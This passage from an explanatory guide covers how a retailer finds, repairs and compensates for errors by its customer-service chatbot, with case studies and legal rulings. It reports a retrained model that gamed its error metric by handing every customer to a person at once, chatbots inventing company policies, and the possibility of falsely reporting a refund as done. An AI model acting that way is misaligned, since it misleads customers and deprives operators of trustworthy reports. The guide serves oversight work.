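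Automated diagnosis also makes mistakes. The Argonne software agreed with experts on 123 of 150 answers, and on 40 of the 52 that its developers had set aside for testing. It couldn't assign a cause to 14% of all answers, down from 41% before improvements. That is good enough to sort a queue, but a person should confirm the cause before anyone starts a costly repair.

### Repairs and their side effects

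The table matches causes to repairs, with rough times for the retailer.

| Cause | Repair | Time | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article is missing, wrong or out of date | Write, edit or withdraw it | Hours | Other answers that use the article change too |
| The search misses a passage, or the software leaves it out | Change how the software splits, ranks or fits in passages | Days or weeks | Results can change for every topic |
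| A tool returns bad data | Repair the tool or the connection to it | Days | Other software may depend on the old behaviour |
| The instructions are wrong or unclear | Rewrite them | Hours, plus testing | Replies on unrelated topics may change |
| The model misuses good passages | Simplify its input, add a guardrail, or replace or retrain the model | Days to months | Guardrails block some good replies, and a new model makes new mistakes |
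| The chatbot should have declined | Use fixed text, hand over or withdraw the topic | Hours | Agents get more work |
| The reviewer or LLM judge was wrong | Correct the mark | Minutes | None for customers |

The last row is easy to forget, but if an LLM judge has wrongly marked good answers as errors, changing the chatbot to fit the judge's ratings will make the chatbot worse.

A guardrail works best when code can detect the error, such as a fee that isn't on the price list. The code can't detect that a reply omits an exception unless it has data on which exceptions apply to the order.

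Retraining is usually the slowest repair and can have strange side effects. Meituan retrained its own model in five rounds, using only errors that it attributed to the model. The share of simulated conversations with a confirmed error fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, which the company wanted to replace. But when the researchers tried another training method on the same corrections, the model learned to hand every customer to a person in its first reply. It passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases, yet a company comparing only error rates would have chosen it. Its error rate was 1.88%, slightly lower than the successful model's, because a conversation that ends at once leaves little room for mistakes.

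The retailer shouldn't retrain a model to memorize its returns rule, because the rule will change again. Jiang and colleagues at Meituan keep each correction with the policy in force at the time, so that the model learns to follow the policy it receives.

### When to switch a topic off first

If an error could injure a customer or cause a permanent loss, the retailer should immediately stop the chatbot from answering, even if the cause is still unknown.

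For cheaper errors, the retailer can compare the harm from waiting for a fix with the cost of switching the chatbot off for that topic. The outdated returns article misleads about 32 customers a day, who lose perhaps £4 each, or £128 in total. Sending all returns questions to agents would add about 470 conversations a day. At six minutes each and £20 an hour, that would cost more than £900 a day, and customers would have to queue.

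A narrower switch is much cheaper. Ordinary software can check whether the order contains in-ear headphones and, if it does, send the return request to an agent. If that catches about 32 conversations a day, agents need just over three hours to handle them, which costs £64. The switch should use the order record where possible, because customers describe headphones in too many ways for a list of words to catch them all.

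If staff know that withdrawing one article will solve the problem, they can simply withdraw it. Switching off is more useful when the cause is unclear or the repair will take days.

### Choosing what to fix first

Reviewers will soon find more errors than engineers can fix. Staff should first group the errors by cause, because one article or tool may account for dozens of them. Leung and colleagues designed their list of error types so that developers could find the most common ones and aim improvements at them.

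The retailer can then rank the groups by frequency times severity. Frequency should come from the weighted random sample, not from complaints. Here is an invented list for one month:

| Error | Customers affected | Loss per customer | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty goods wrongly refused | 120 | £40 | £4,800 |
| Opened headphones wrongly accepted | 950 | £4 | £3,800 |
| Wrong deadline for a manufacturer's warranty | 4 | £200 | £800 |
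| Wrong delivery day | 1,500 | £0.50 | £750 |
| Refund too small after part-payment by gift card | 30 | £15 | £450 |

The retailer shouldn't rank the errors by total alone. It should fix the warranty error first, despite its low total, because it can't reverse those losses. It should fix the headphone error next because withdrawing an article is quick. The estimate for faulty goods is also very uncertain. If it comes from two errors among 500 high-stakes conversations, the 95% interval runs from about 30 to 430 customers. Staff should look for more examples before starting a large project.

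Repeated questions can distort the ranking in another way. The 1,229 conversations in the Argonne study began with 927 different questions, one of which appeared 33 times. An engineer counting separate faults should count that question once. A retailer also needs to count every repetition, because each one is another customer with a wrong answer.

Teams may also repair the errors that are easiest to identify. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) analysed 495 thumbs-down ratings of an internal assistant at the chip company NVIDIA. In about 5% of cases, the assistant had sent the question to the wrong specialist component, such as sending a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays. In another 3%, it had rephrased the question wrongly. The team worked on these two types and left the other 91.5% under "other errors".

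The new routing model was a tenth of the size of the old one and 70% faster, but had the same 96% accuracy. The change saved time and money, though the results don't show that fewer employees got a wrong answer.

Software can help sort the failures. *AgentFixer* (2026) describes tools that grade each failure as minor, moderate or critical and recommend a repair. One tool found a critical failure in a 200-megabyte log, which would take a person a long time to read. The retailer should still set its own grades for customer harm, since a technical failure that looks critical may not harm any customer.

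### Airbnb's labels from working agents

To trace an error to its cause, someone has to record which part of the system failed, and customer service agents are well placed to do this. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Airbnb in which 40 agents labelled more than 5,000 cases while serving customers in the United States, who wrote by message and expected a reply within hours.

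For each case, the system drafted two replies. The agent chose the better one and recorded whether they would use it and why, which helped retrain the model that writes replies. The agent also rated the relevance of the articles behind that reply and named any missing information, which helped retrain the search and ranking models. Each agent labelled about 11 cases a day, and the median times for the four steps add up to just under six minutes.

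Airbnb previously labelled old conversations separately from live work, and each model update took three months. The new process cut this to weeks. The table compares the original system with versions retrained on the two kinds of data.

| Measure | Original | Separate labels | Agents' live labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of relevant articles in the top 75 results (recall) | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
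| Share of the top 8 results that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Correctness rose from 0.851 to 0.882, which means roughly a fifth fewer incorrect replies. But retraining on the separate labels achieved about half of the gains in recall and correctness, so the gains were not all due to live labelling. The test cases also came from the live-labelling trial, which may have favoured the models trained on its data. The trial was short and covered only English, and Zhao and colleagues warn that agents might tire of labelling.

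Choosing training examples by preference alone raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766, but the chatbot's citations matched the agents' less often, and the citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Using only preferred replies that agents had also adopted raised the citation score to 0.137 and kept part of the gain in helpfulness. People may prefer a reply because it reads well, so a retailer that trains on preferences should also check accuracy.

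Airbnb's agents saw the drafts before customers did, but the retailer's reviewers read replies that customers have already received. Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents could label after replying instead, in a separate comparison of about 2,000 cases. The delay made almost no difference to the quality of labels for preference, adoption and relevance, but the agreement score for missing information fell from 76.5% to 63.9%. An agent who has just looked up a policy knows which article the system lacked, but may forget it later.

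Most of the labels should therefore suit review after the fact, though the agents who labelled late had handled the cases themselves, while the retailer's reviewers have never spoken to the customer. The retailer can get better labels for missing information from agents who take over conversations from the chatbot. Wu and colleagues built this into their agents' screen, which shows the chatbot's attempt beside up to 50 candidate articles. If the right article is there but ranked too low, the agent selects it. If no article covers the question, the case goes to the people who maintain the search or the articles.

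### DoorDash's simulated customers

A fix that works in one conversation may fail in the next, and testing it on real customers puts them at risk. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how DoorDash tests changes on simulated customers first.

The process starts with people reading conversations. DoorDash's reviewers noticed that the chatbot misread fields and suggested policies that didn't exist, apparently because its input contained too much raw data. The team wrote a pass/fail evaluation for an LLM judge to use on such hallucinations, and revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts matched people's closely enough. They also turned the failed conversations into test scenarios.

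Another language model then plays the customer. It receives a character, a story and an aim from an old transcript, for example a frustrated person who wants a full refund. It responds to whatever the chatbot writes, and usually asks for a human agent only after several unhelpful replies. Simulated tools supply the order and delivery records. DoorDash can run more than 200 of these conversations in under five minutes, so testing a change now takes hours instead of days.

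The team fixed this by giving the model a short, structured summary of the case instead of the raw records. Early versions left out important facts or remained too cluttered, and the team tried dozens of designs. Hallucinations in simulation eventually fell by 90%. DoorDash reports that the improvement carried over to live conversations, but it gives neither the original rate nor a live figure. As when tuning a judge, a retailer should set aside some test cases for the final measurement.

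Before releasing a change, DoorDash runs all of its more than 50 evaluations to check that the change hasn't made something else worse, such as tone. It then runs an A/B test, in which some customers get the new version and others get the old one, and keeps monitoring live conversations with the same evaluations.

Simulations can make a chatbot look better than it is if the simulated customer has too much information. Meituan's simulated customers are given only what a real customer would have seen, so they can't reveal the result of an order lookup before the chatbot has made it. A refund counts only if the simulated system has carried it out, so the chatbot fails the test if it falsely reports success.

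Even a careful simulation can't replace the live comparison. After Meituan's first round of retraining, errors in simulation fell from 6.42% to 4.35%, but the gap between its model's satisfaction ratings and GPT-5.4's widened from 4.6 to 8.0 points. The retraining may not have caused the wider gap, because few customers left ratings and conditions changed between the two periods. The gap had closed by the last two versions. A person had to approve each new version, and the company kept the previous one ready as a fallback.

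### Quick patches or general fixes

The Government Digital Service does not make "ad-hoc fixes" to GOV.UK Chat for specific queries. The chatbot covers all the guidance on GOV.UK, so the team's rule is that "Solutions must generalise". For example, the team changed the ranking to favour more current and relevant types of document, instead of correcting individual answers drawn from old pages. Every change must also improve at least one of the team's six quality criteria without harming the others.

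When a service covers many subjects, there is a strong argument for fixing the cause of an error and not just the wrong answer. Correcting a chatbot's answer about capital gains tax on a house given to a sister might not correct its answer about a flat given to a nephew. Staff could write thousands of these corrections and most customers would still be exposed to the original fault.

The argument for a patch is that customers keep getting the wrong answer while engineers work on a better fix. If the retailer waited six weeks for a general improvement to its search, the returns article would mislead more than 1,300 further customers. Someone could add "We do not accept opened in-ear headphones" to the chatbot's instructions in five minutes.

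That sentence could easily make other answers wrong. A customer whose headphones arrived faulty will also have opened them, so the chatbot may now refuse a return that the retailer should accept. This error would affect fewer customers than the original one, but each would lose the price of the headphones instead of £4, and many would never complain.

Patches can also affect questions that seem unrelated. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) examines four failed edits to systems that store and retrieve notes. Two of the edits reordered or shortened the retrieved text and pushed the right note out of the model's input. A third brought in a note nearly identical to the right one, and the answer drifted towards the wording of the added note. The fourth changed the instructions for answering and broke 15 answers, although the right note was still in the model's input for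 13 of them.

Even a useful change to a chatbot's instructions can make some errors more common. Jiang and colleagues at Argonne told their chatbot to stop asking unnecessary follow-up questions, and tested the change on 288 questions. The chatbot asked fewer unnecessary questions, but it also failed more often to ask for details it needed. Improvements outnumbered regressions by about four to one, which may be acceptable for advice on supercomputers but not for refunds.

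The retailer can reasonably use patches in an emergency, as long as ordinary software applies them only to the right orders and each has an owner and an expiry date. Patches should also go through the same tests as any other change. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends treating every change to the instructions like a change to code, and never changing the model and the instructions at the same time, because nobody could then tell which caused a new problem.

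Unlike patching the chatbot, correcting a wrong article fixes the source for all questions that depend on it, however customers phrase them. The Government Digital Service's rule concerns changes to the chatbot, so it presumably wouldn't stop anyone from correcting a page.

### Repairing the returns error

The reviewer of the 10 June conversation recorded that the reply left out the headphone exclusion. The investigator found in the log that the order lookup had returned both items and the right delivery date, so the tools had worked. The passages in the model's input came from the old returns article, and none mentioned headphones. The new article, which contains the exclusion, was also in the knowledge base, but the search hadn't retrieved it.

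The investigator replays the question ten times with the exclusion in the input and the old article removed. The model explains the exclusion every time, so it is probably not the cause of the error. The investigator then removes only the old article and lets the search run normally. The search finds the new article's general rule but still misses the exclusion, which is in a separate passage that never mentions opened items. An editor therefore withdraws the old article and moves the exclusion into the same paragraph as the general rule. This takes an afternoon and requires no change to the search software.

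Next, staff write regression tests, which are stored cases that they will rerun after every change.

| Customer's situation | What the reply must do |
|---|---|
| Has opened headphones and a phone case, and asks about "an opened item" | Ask which item, or explain that the headphones can't go back |
| "I tried the earbuds on. Can I send them back?" | Explain the exclusion |
| Has opened only the phone case | Accept the return and give the right deadline |
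| Has unopened headphones | Accept the return and give the right deadline |
| Has headphones that arrived faulty | Follow the rule on faulty goods, not the exclusion |

The last three cases would catch a repair that made the chatbot refuse too much. Each test specifies what the reply must do instead of storing a model answer to match. In *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), tests that required an exact match did 26.2 percentage points worse on reworded cases, compared with 5.8 points for tests that checked for required properties. The property tests still missed 11% of harmful changes and wrongly rejected 8% of harmless ones, so staff should read the failures before they cancel a release.

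Staff also have to delete any old test that requires the chatbot to accept opened headphones. Otherwise the test will reject the correct answer. *Self-Regression-Test* deliberately stored faulty results as if they were correct, and the tests then blocked 31% of good repairs. A method for retiring bad requirements cut this to 8%.

Running each test once isn't enough, because the chatbot's replies vary. If the error appears in one reply out of ten, ten runs have only a 65% chance of showing it. The Argonne team found that rerunning an unchanged system changed about a quarter of its individual responses. The retailer should therefore rerun the old version and compare the new version with that rerun. Staff also need to see which cases went from pass to fail, since new errors can cancel out improvements in the total.

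The tests then become part of a permanent set that covers other common requests and past failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning such a set whenever the model, the instructions or the ranking method changes, and after major updates to the documents. Adding one sentence to a retailer's returns policy can count as a major update.

For most changes, the retailer would then release the new version to perhaps 5% of customers, watch for problems and expand gradually. Shukla and colleagues recommend this approach, with a clear procedure for going back to the old version. But here it would leave the other 95% of customers with an article that the retailer knows to be wrong. Once the tests pass, it is better to withdraw the article for everyone at once. (Customers already misled still need a remedy.)

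Finally, reviewers check live conversations. Suppose about 12,000 customers a month ask whether they can return something, and the old article caused errors in 950 of those conversations, or 8%. In the week after the repair, reviewers read a random sample of 200 new conversations about returns and look only for this error. They mark the conversations themselves instead of relying on the LLM judge, because its old error rates may no longer apply. At two minutes per conversation, this takes less than seven hours.

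At the old rate, reviewers would expect to find 16 errors in the 200 conversations. If they find none, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1.5%, or 180 conversations a month. This is strong evidence of a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the error has gone. Only about 16 of the 200 conversations would be about opened headphones, and all 16 answers could be correct even if the repair still failed for one in six of these customers.

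A more focused check would use order records to find conversations about returning opened headphones. If reviewers read 100 of these and found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 3%, or about 28 customers a month. With 32 such conversations a day, the retailer would have 100 to review within four days of the repair.

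## Finding, telling and compensating the customers who were misled

Withdrawing the old returns article protects future customers who ask about opened headphones, but about 950 customers have already had the wrong answer. Some have paid to post back a pair that the warehouse will reject, and few of them know that the chatbot was wrong. In a similar case in February 2023, Air Canada admitted that its chatbot had misled a customer and made a note to update the chatbot, but didn't refund the customer.

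### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page stating that the policy doesn't cover requests made after the trip.

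Moffatt bought one-way tickets for C$794.98 and C$845.38 and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Months of emails followed. On 5 February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Three days later, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said that Air Canada had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt didn't accept.

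The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a customer has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly told them something untrue or misleading, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The link was no defence, because Air Canada couldn't explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.

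A year after the airline admitted the error, Moffatt won C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The decision doesn't specify what reasonable care would have involved, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A company with records of sampled conversations and tested repairs would have had more evidence to offer. The award went only to Moffatt, so any other customer who got the same advice and gave up after the first refusal got nothing from it.

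### Rulings since then

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, went further in May 2026. A cosmetic clinic's chatbot had described the two doctors who run it as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither doctor holds. Klingebiel (2026) explains in *Liability for AI* that the court attributed the false statements to the clinic itself, and that accurate training data would not have been a defence.

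The clinic switched the chatbot off as soon as a consumer association complained, then added an instruction and a keyword filter to stop the claim from recurring. The case continued because the clinic refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat the claim. The court used the quick repair against the clinic, reasoning that a company able to change its chatbot so easily controlled it and could have made the change before launch. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not yet final in June. The order bars the clinic from repeating the claim but doesn't require it to contact or compensate any patient.

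In June 2026, a Munich court held Google responsible for false statements in the AI summaries that appear with its search results. The court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves, according to *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). Google told reporters it would appeal, according to Security Management. The Hamm court had likewise rejected the clinic's argument that consumers know chatbots make mistakes. These cases give little support to an operator that relies on a disclaimer and a link.

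China's best-known ruling, by contrast, favoured the company. An AI app had told a user about a university campus that didn't exist, and promised to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan, Sixth Tone reports, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG explains that the app's promise didn't bind the company behind it, and that under Chinese law an error alone doesn't make a provider liable. The claimant has to show that the provider was at fault, and clear warnings and technical safeguards count in the provider's favour.

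The Chinese app was answering a question about a university its operator didn't run, whereas the airline's and the clinic's chatbots were describing their own businesses. The position of a retailer whose chatbot misstates the retailer's returns policy looks much more like Air Canada's. But these decisions come from different countries and branches of law, so none of them settles what a British court would do.

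### The rule that Cursor's chatbot invented

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers made by Anysphere, found that the software logged them out when they switched between devices. One of them asked customer support why, and a chatbot called "Sam" replied that Cursor allowed only one device per subscription as a core security policy, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*. Cursor had no such policy. The logouts apparently came from a bug that affected people with slow connections.

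Anysphere learned of the error from its customers, who were discussing it on Reddit and Hacker News. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes reports of users cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy." Truell's reply took three hours, by which time the story had spread, according to CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*. The company also fixed the bug, began labelling AI replies in its support emails, and refunded the developer who raised the issue, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

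Three hours is quick, but a correction on Reddit mainly reaches people who read Reddit. A customer who believed Sam and paid for a second subscription had no reason to look for one. A New York Times article excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* reports that the chatbot gave "several customers" the false rule. Truell's apologies, as Slashdot quotes them, don't mention contacting the other customers. Since the false rule went out by email, the company presumably had an address for everyone who received it, and could have found most of them by searching its sent messages for "one device".

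Klingebiel notes that from 2 August 2026, EU law requires companies to tell people when they are communicating with an AI system. Labelling AI replies helps customers decide how far to trust them, but a label on every reply doesn't show which ones were wrong.

### Searching past conversations

A lookback is a search of past conversations for every customer who received the same wrong answer. The retailer can run one only if it has kept the transcripts and can link them to customers.

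Staff first write down the error precisely enough that two people would pick out the same conversations. For the returns error, they might write: "The chatbot said that customers can return opened items within 14 days, the customer's order included in-ear headphones, and the reply didn't mention the exclusion." They also list exceptions, such as customers whose headphones arrived faulty (the retailer should accept those returns) and customers who were clearly asking only about a phone case.

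Next, they establish when the error started and stopped. It started on 12 May, when the retailer began refusing opened in-ear headphones, which may be weeks before the first complaint. It stopped when the old article disappeared from the chatbot's search index, which may be hours after an editor withdrew it. Suppose the error lasted a month. If a model update or a new instruction caused an error, staff can find the start date in the record of changes. If nobody knows the cause, they can search back through earlier conversations until they reach several weeks without an example of the error.

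The search itself is awkward because the error is an omission, and software can't search for a sentence that isn't there. Staff can combine several clues instead:

- The log shows which replies drew on the old article.
- Software can compare replies by meaning, in the same way that retrieval compares passages, and pick out those closest to the known wrong answers.
- The order record shows whether the customer had bought in-ear headphones. For customers who weren't logged in, a search for words such as "earbuds" has to serve instead.

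About 12,000 conversations that month were about returns. Suppose the search produces 1,400 candidates. A person reads each one, which takes about 47 hours at two minutes per conversation, and confirms that 900 of the customers were misled. In the other 500 conversations, perhaps the headphones were unopened or faulty, or the chatbot mentioned the exclusion later. An LLM judge could do the first pass if staff calibrated it on this error.

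The search will have missed some customers. To estimate how many, staff read a random sample of 400 of the 10,600 returns conversations that the search didn't pick out, which takes another 13 hours. (Lawyers who use software to search through documents for a court case call this an elusion test.) If they find two errors, the estimate is:

2/400 × 10,600 = 53 missed customers

The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 15 to 190. So the search probably found about 94% of the affected customers, but it could have found as few as 83%.

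Staff should then work out why the search missed those two conversations. Perhaps neither customer was logged in, and both wrote "buds". Adding that word and running the search again may turn up 30 more cases. The retailer needs a fresh sample after that, because it adjusted the search to catch the errors in the first one. Even if 400 new conversations contain no errors, the search could still have missed up to about 80 customers, by the rule of three.

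The 12,000 conversations also leave out some questions about returns, because the sorting software misfiles them. Searching the log for the old article takes almost no effort, so staff can do this for all 300,000 conversations.

This work takes 60 hours, or about £1,200 at £20 an hour, for an error that costs each customer £4. It is worth doing here because 900 people are affected, but the retailer couldn't do it for every mistake its reviewers find. If an error is dangerous, such as telling people that a swollen battery is safe to charge, staff should immediately contact everyone who may have been misled and confirm the details later.

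### Whom to tell, and how soon

A message is most useful to a customer who is likely to have believed the answer, stands to lose something by it, and still has time to act. Here is how the retailer might treat the errors it ranked for repair:

| Error | Customers affected | Can they still act? | What the retailer does |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Wrong deadline for a manufacturer's warranty | 4 | Perhaps, for a few days | Phones each of them the same day |
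| Faulty goods wrongly refused | 120 | Yes | Emails an offer to take the item back, then a reminder |
| Opened headphones wrongly accepted | 900 found | Yes, until they post the parcel | Emails all of them and refunds any postage |
| Refund too small after part-payment by gift card | 30 | They don't need to | Pays the difference and explains why |
| Wrong delivery day | 1,500 | No, the parcel has arrived | Sends nothing |

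Records can show whether some customers relied on the answer. If the warehouse has received the headphones, the customer relied on it. Wrong refusals leave no such record, so the retailer should assume that customers believed them unless there is evidence that they didn't.

Staff should read the newest candidates first and write to customers as they confirm each batch, without waiting for the completeness check. Someone who got the wrong answer three weeks ago has either posted the headphones or forgotten about them, but someone who got it yesterday probably hasn't posted them yet, so a message can still save them money.

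### What to write

The message should identify the wrong answer, give the right one, and explain what the retailer will do about it. For example:

"On 10 June, our chatbot told you that you could return opened items within 14 days. It should have added that we don't accept opened in-ear headphones. We're sorry. If you haven't posted yours, please keep them. If you have, we'll refund your postage and send them back to you free of charge. You don't need to reply."

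The subject line should mention the return, since many people will delete an email headed "An update to our service". Fraudsters often imitate refund notices, so the message shouldn't ask for card details or include a payment link. The retailer can refund the card used for the order. It should also give its agents a copy of the message before sending it, because customers who call may otherwise reach someone who has never heard of the error.

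Air Canada admitted the error in its reply to Moffatt and linked to the correct policy, but the link was of no use because Moffatt had already travelled.

### Whether to honour the promise

The tribunal in Moffatt's case applied the usual principle for misrepresentation, which is to put the customer in the position they would have been in without the wrong statement. Most of the retailer's customers had already bought the headphones when they asked the chatbot. If it had answered correctly, they would have kept the headphones and saved about £4 in postage, so the retailer would refund that amount under this principle.

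A customer who asked before buying, though, might have chosen another pair, or none, if they had known they couldn't return these. The fair remedy for them is a full refund. The retailer can tell the two groups apart by comparing the time of the chat with the time of the order. Moffatt also asked before buying, and the award covered the difference between the fares paid and the bereavement fares, roughly what the chatbot had promised.

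The retailer could honour the promise for everyone. If the headphones cost £30 and it can't resell them, this would cost up to £27,000, compared with at most £3,600 for postage. Some retailers would pay that to avoid arguing with 900 customers. For smaller promises, such as a delivery fee that the chatbot understated by £2, honouring the promise is clearly better, because a six-minute phone call costs as much as the discount.

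Larger promises are harder to deal with. In 2026, the chatbot at BMW Toronto offered a customer C$27,162.79 for his car, exactly what he still owed on it. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) recounts that an employee later withdrew the offer and that the dealership reinstated it after a call from CBC News. According to The Drive, the sales manager told CBC that an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake the debt for the dealership's price. The customer had no obvious way to detect the error, so honouring the offer was reasonable. But he got his money only after a national broadcaster called, and a company should do the same for customers who complain quietly or not at all.

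In another case, a chatbot reportedly gave a British customer 80% off an order worth more than £8,000, though the details are uncertain because the story comes from an anonymous Reddit post. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal article, argues that a business should stand behind whatever its chatbot says. That seems too broad, because a customer offered 80% off may well suspect a mistake, and English courts can refuse to enforce a contract if the buyer knew the price was an error. The retailer could honour any promise that a reasonable customer would have believed. For other promises, it could compensate customers only for what they lost by relying on them.

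Someone should check the compensation arithmetic, whatever the policy. Based on the tribunal's own figures for fares, charges and taxes, the damages should have been C$670.88. It awarded C$650.88 because it made two C$10 errors when adding them up.

### Paying without a claim form

Many people won't ask for money even if a company tells them they can have it. In a 2019 study of class-action settlements, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission found that the median claims rate was 9% where consumers had to file a claim. Misled customers may respond differently, since they receive a personal message about a recent purchase and don't have to deal with a court settlement, but few will fill in a form for £4.

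The retailer should therefore pay automatically wherever its records show the loss. It can do this for gift-card refunds, because the order record contains the right amount. For postage, it can pay a flat £4 when the warehouse receives the headphones. Customers who paid more can send a receipt.

Some remedies do need a response from the customer. The 120 customers with faulty goods have to decide whether to send them back, and many will miss the first email. A reminder a week later, or a text message, costs little compared with the average loss of £40. The retailer should also count how many people respond. If only 12 of the 120 do, it should try phoning the rest before concluding that they don't want a refund.

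### Customers who weren't logged in

Suppose 200 of the 900 customers used the chatbot without logging in, and 80 of them typed an order number or email address. The retailer can use these details to contact those 80. If the software hid the details from reviewers, the separate team with access to them can send the messages.

The retailer has no direct way to reach the other 120. It can show a correction when someone next opens the chat window in the same browser, but this fails if the person has cleared their cookies or switched devices. Since browsers are often shared, the correction should state the rule without repeating what the customer wrote. A notice on the returns page will reach some of the others.

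The warehouse can help more than either of these. For the next two months, staff there could refund the postage on every opened pair of in-ear headphones that arrives, without asking whether the customer had used the chatbot. This would also compensate most of the roughly 53 customers the search missed, if they acted on the chatbot's answer. A few people who never used the chatbot would get £4 they aren't owed, but asking for proof would cost more than it saved.

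Trying to identify anonymous customers from their internet addresses would be too intrusive for the sake of £4. If the chatbot's bad advice puts lives in danger, as advice about a battery might, the retailer can do better by writing to everyone who bought the product, because its sales records list far more of the people at risk than its chat logs do.

### Why not write to everyone?

The retailer could skip the search and send a correction to all 12,000 customers who asked about returns. This would reach nearly everyone it needs to, and it wouldn't depend on staff deciding who had been harmed, which matters because companies have an interest in keeping that group small.

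But about 11,000 of those customers got a correct answer. Some would misread the message and wrongly conclude that they couldn't return an opened phone case. Others would contact the retailer to ask whether it applied to them.

Writing to the 10,600 customers outside the search results would cost £1,060 if 5% of them replied and each reply took an agent six minutes, or £2. About 0.5% of them, or 53 people, received the wrong answer and could lose £4 each, so the messages would save them at most £212 in total. The benefit exceeds the cost only if the error costs each affected customer more than £20. For a missed warranty worth £200, the retailer should write to everyone.

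Customers who keep getting irrelevant corrections may also stop opening them. It is hard to know how serious this is, because there seems to be little research on how people respond when a company corrects something its chatbot told them.

A public list of corrections would avoid most of these problems. Newspapers routinely publish corrections, and a retailer could do the same on its help pages, giving the dates, the wrong answer and the right one. Few customers would read the list, but anyone who suspected that the chatbot had misled them could check it, as could a journalist or a regulator.

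### What the law requires

British financial firms have the clearest duties. Their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers customers "who have not complained" in its *DISP 1.3 Complaints handling rules*, though as guidance rather than as a rule. A firm that discovers a recurring or systemic problem, through complaints or otherwise, should find out how widespread and severe the harm might be. It should then consider whether it would be fair and reasonable to offer those customers redress before they claim it, which may include contacting them.

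The Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules in force since July 2023, is stronger. *PRIN 2A.2 Cross-cutting obligations* requires a firm that identifies foreseeable harm to retail customers from its own acts or omissions to act in good faith and take appropriate action to put it right, "including providing redress where appropriate". The firm might identify the harm through complaints, internal monitoring or "any other source". Neither text mentions chatbots, but a bank whose reviewers found that its chatbot had misstated an overdraft fee would have identified the harm through internal monitoring. The bank would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a language model getting a fee wrong, though it could argue that the particular error was unforeseeable.

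If nobody has complained, the FCA's *PRIN 2A.10 Redress or other appropriate action* lists what firms should weigh, including the available evidence, similar complaints, and the Financial Ombudsman Service's decisions in comparable cases. The FCA added guidance on redress in March 2026. A Mondaq commentary on the FCA's approach warns firms against arbitrary exclusions, such as setting a high minimum loss or limiting a scheme to current customers. A bank should therefore be more cautious than a shop about treating a loss as too small to mention.

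In the United States, the FTC has ordered individual companies to notify their customers. DoNotPay, for example, sold a subscription service advertised as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's output was as good as a human lawyer's. The final order, from February 2025, requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The case was about how the whole service was advertised, so the order doesn't require DoNotPay to trace the people who received a particular wrong answer.

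A shop that sells headphones falls outside the FCA's rules, unless it also offers credit or insurance. Neither British nor American law seems to impose a general duty to search old chatbot conversations and notify everyone who received a wrong answer. Consumer law prohibits misleading customers, and a customer who finds out can complain or sue. But most of the retailer's 900 customers won't find out unless the retailer tells them.

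This gives companies a reason not to review old conversations. A lookback creates a list of people with a possible claim and a record of when the company knew about them. A cautious lawyer might advise fixing the article and leaving the old conversations alone. Financial firms have less freedom to do this under the 2026 guidance. Forvis Mazars' summary of it, *Shaping the future of consumer redress*, lists failing to identify emerging harm and delaying action until the FCA or outside scrutiny prompts it as examples of poor practice.

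For an ordinary retailer, the sums are usually small enough that paying customers costs less than arguing with them. Deciding when to do a lookback is also easier before there is an error to hide, so the retailer could adopt a written rule requiring one within five working days of confirming any error that could have injured someone, caused a loss the retailer can't reverse, or cost customers more than £1,000 in total. A manager who wanted to skip a lookback would have to put the reason in writing.

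## Checking that the oversight works

Each month the retailer reports an error rate of about 2%. A manager, auditor or regulator can't tell from that figure whether the retailer's oversight works, because the people who run the programme also produce the figure, and it would fall if reviewers stopped noticing errors.

### Five measures

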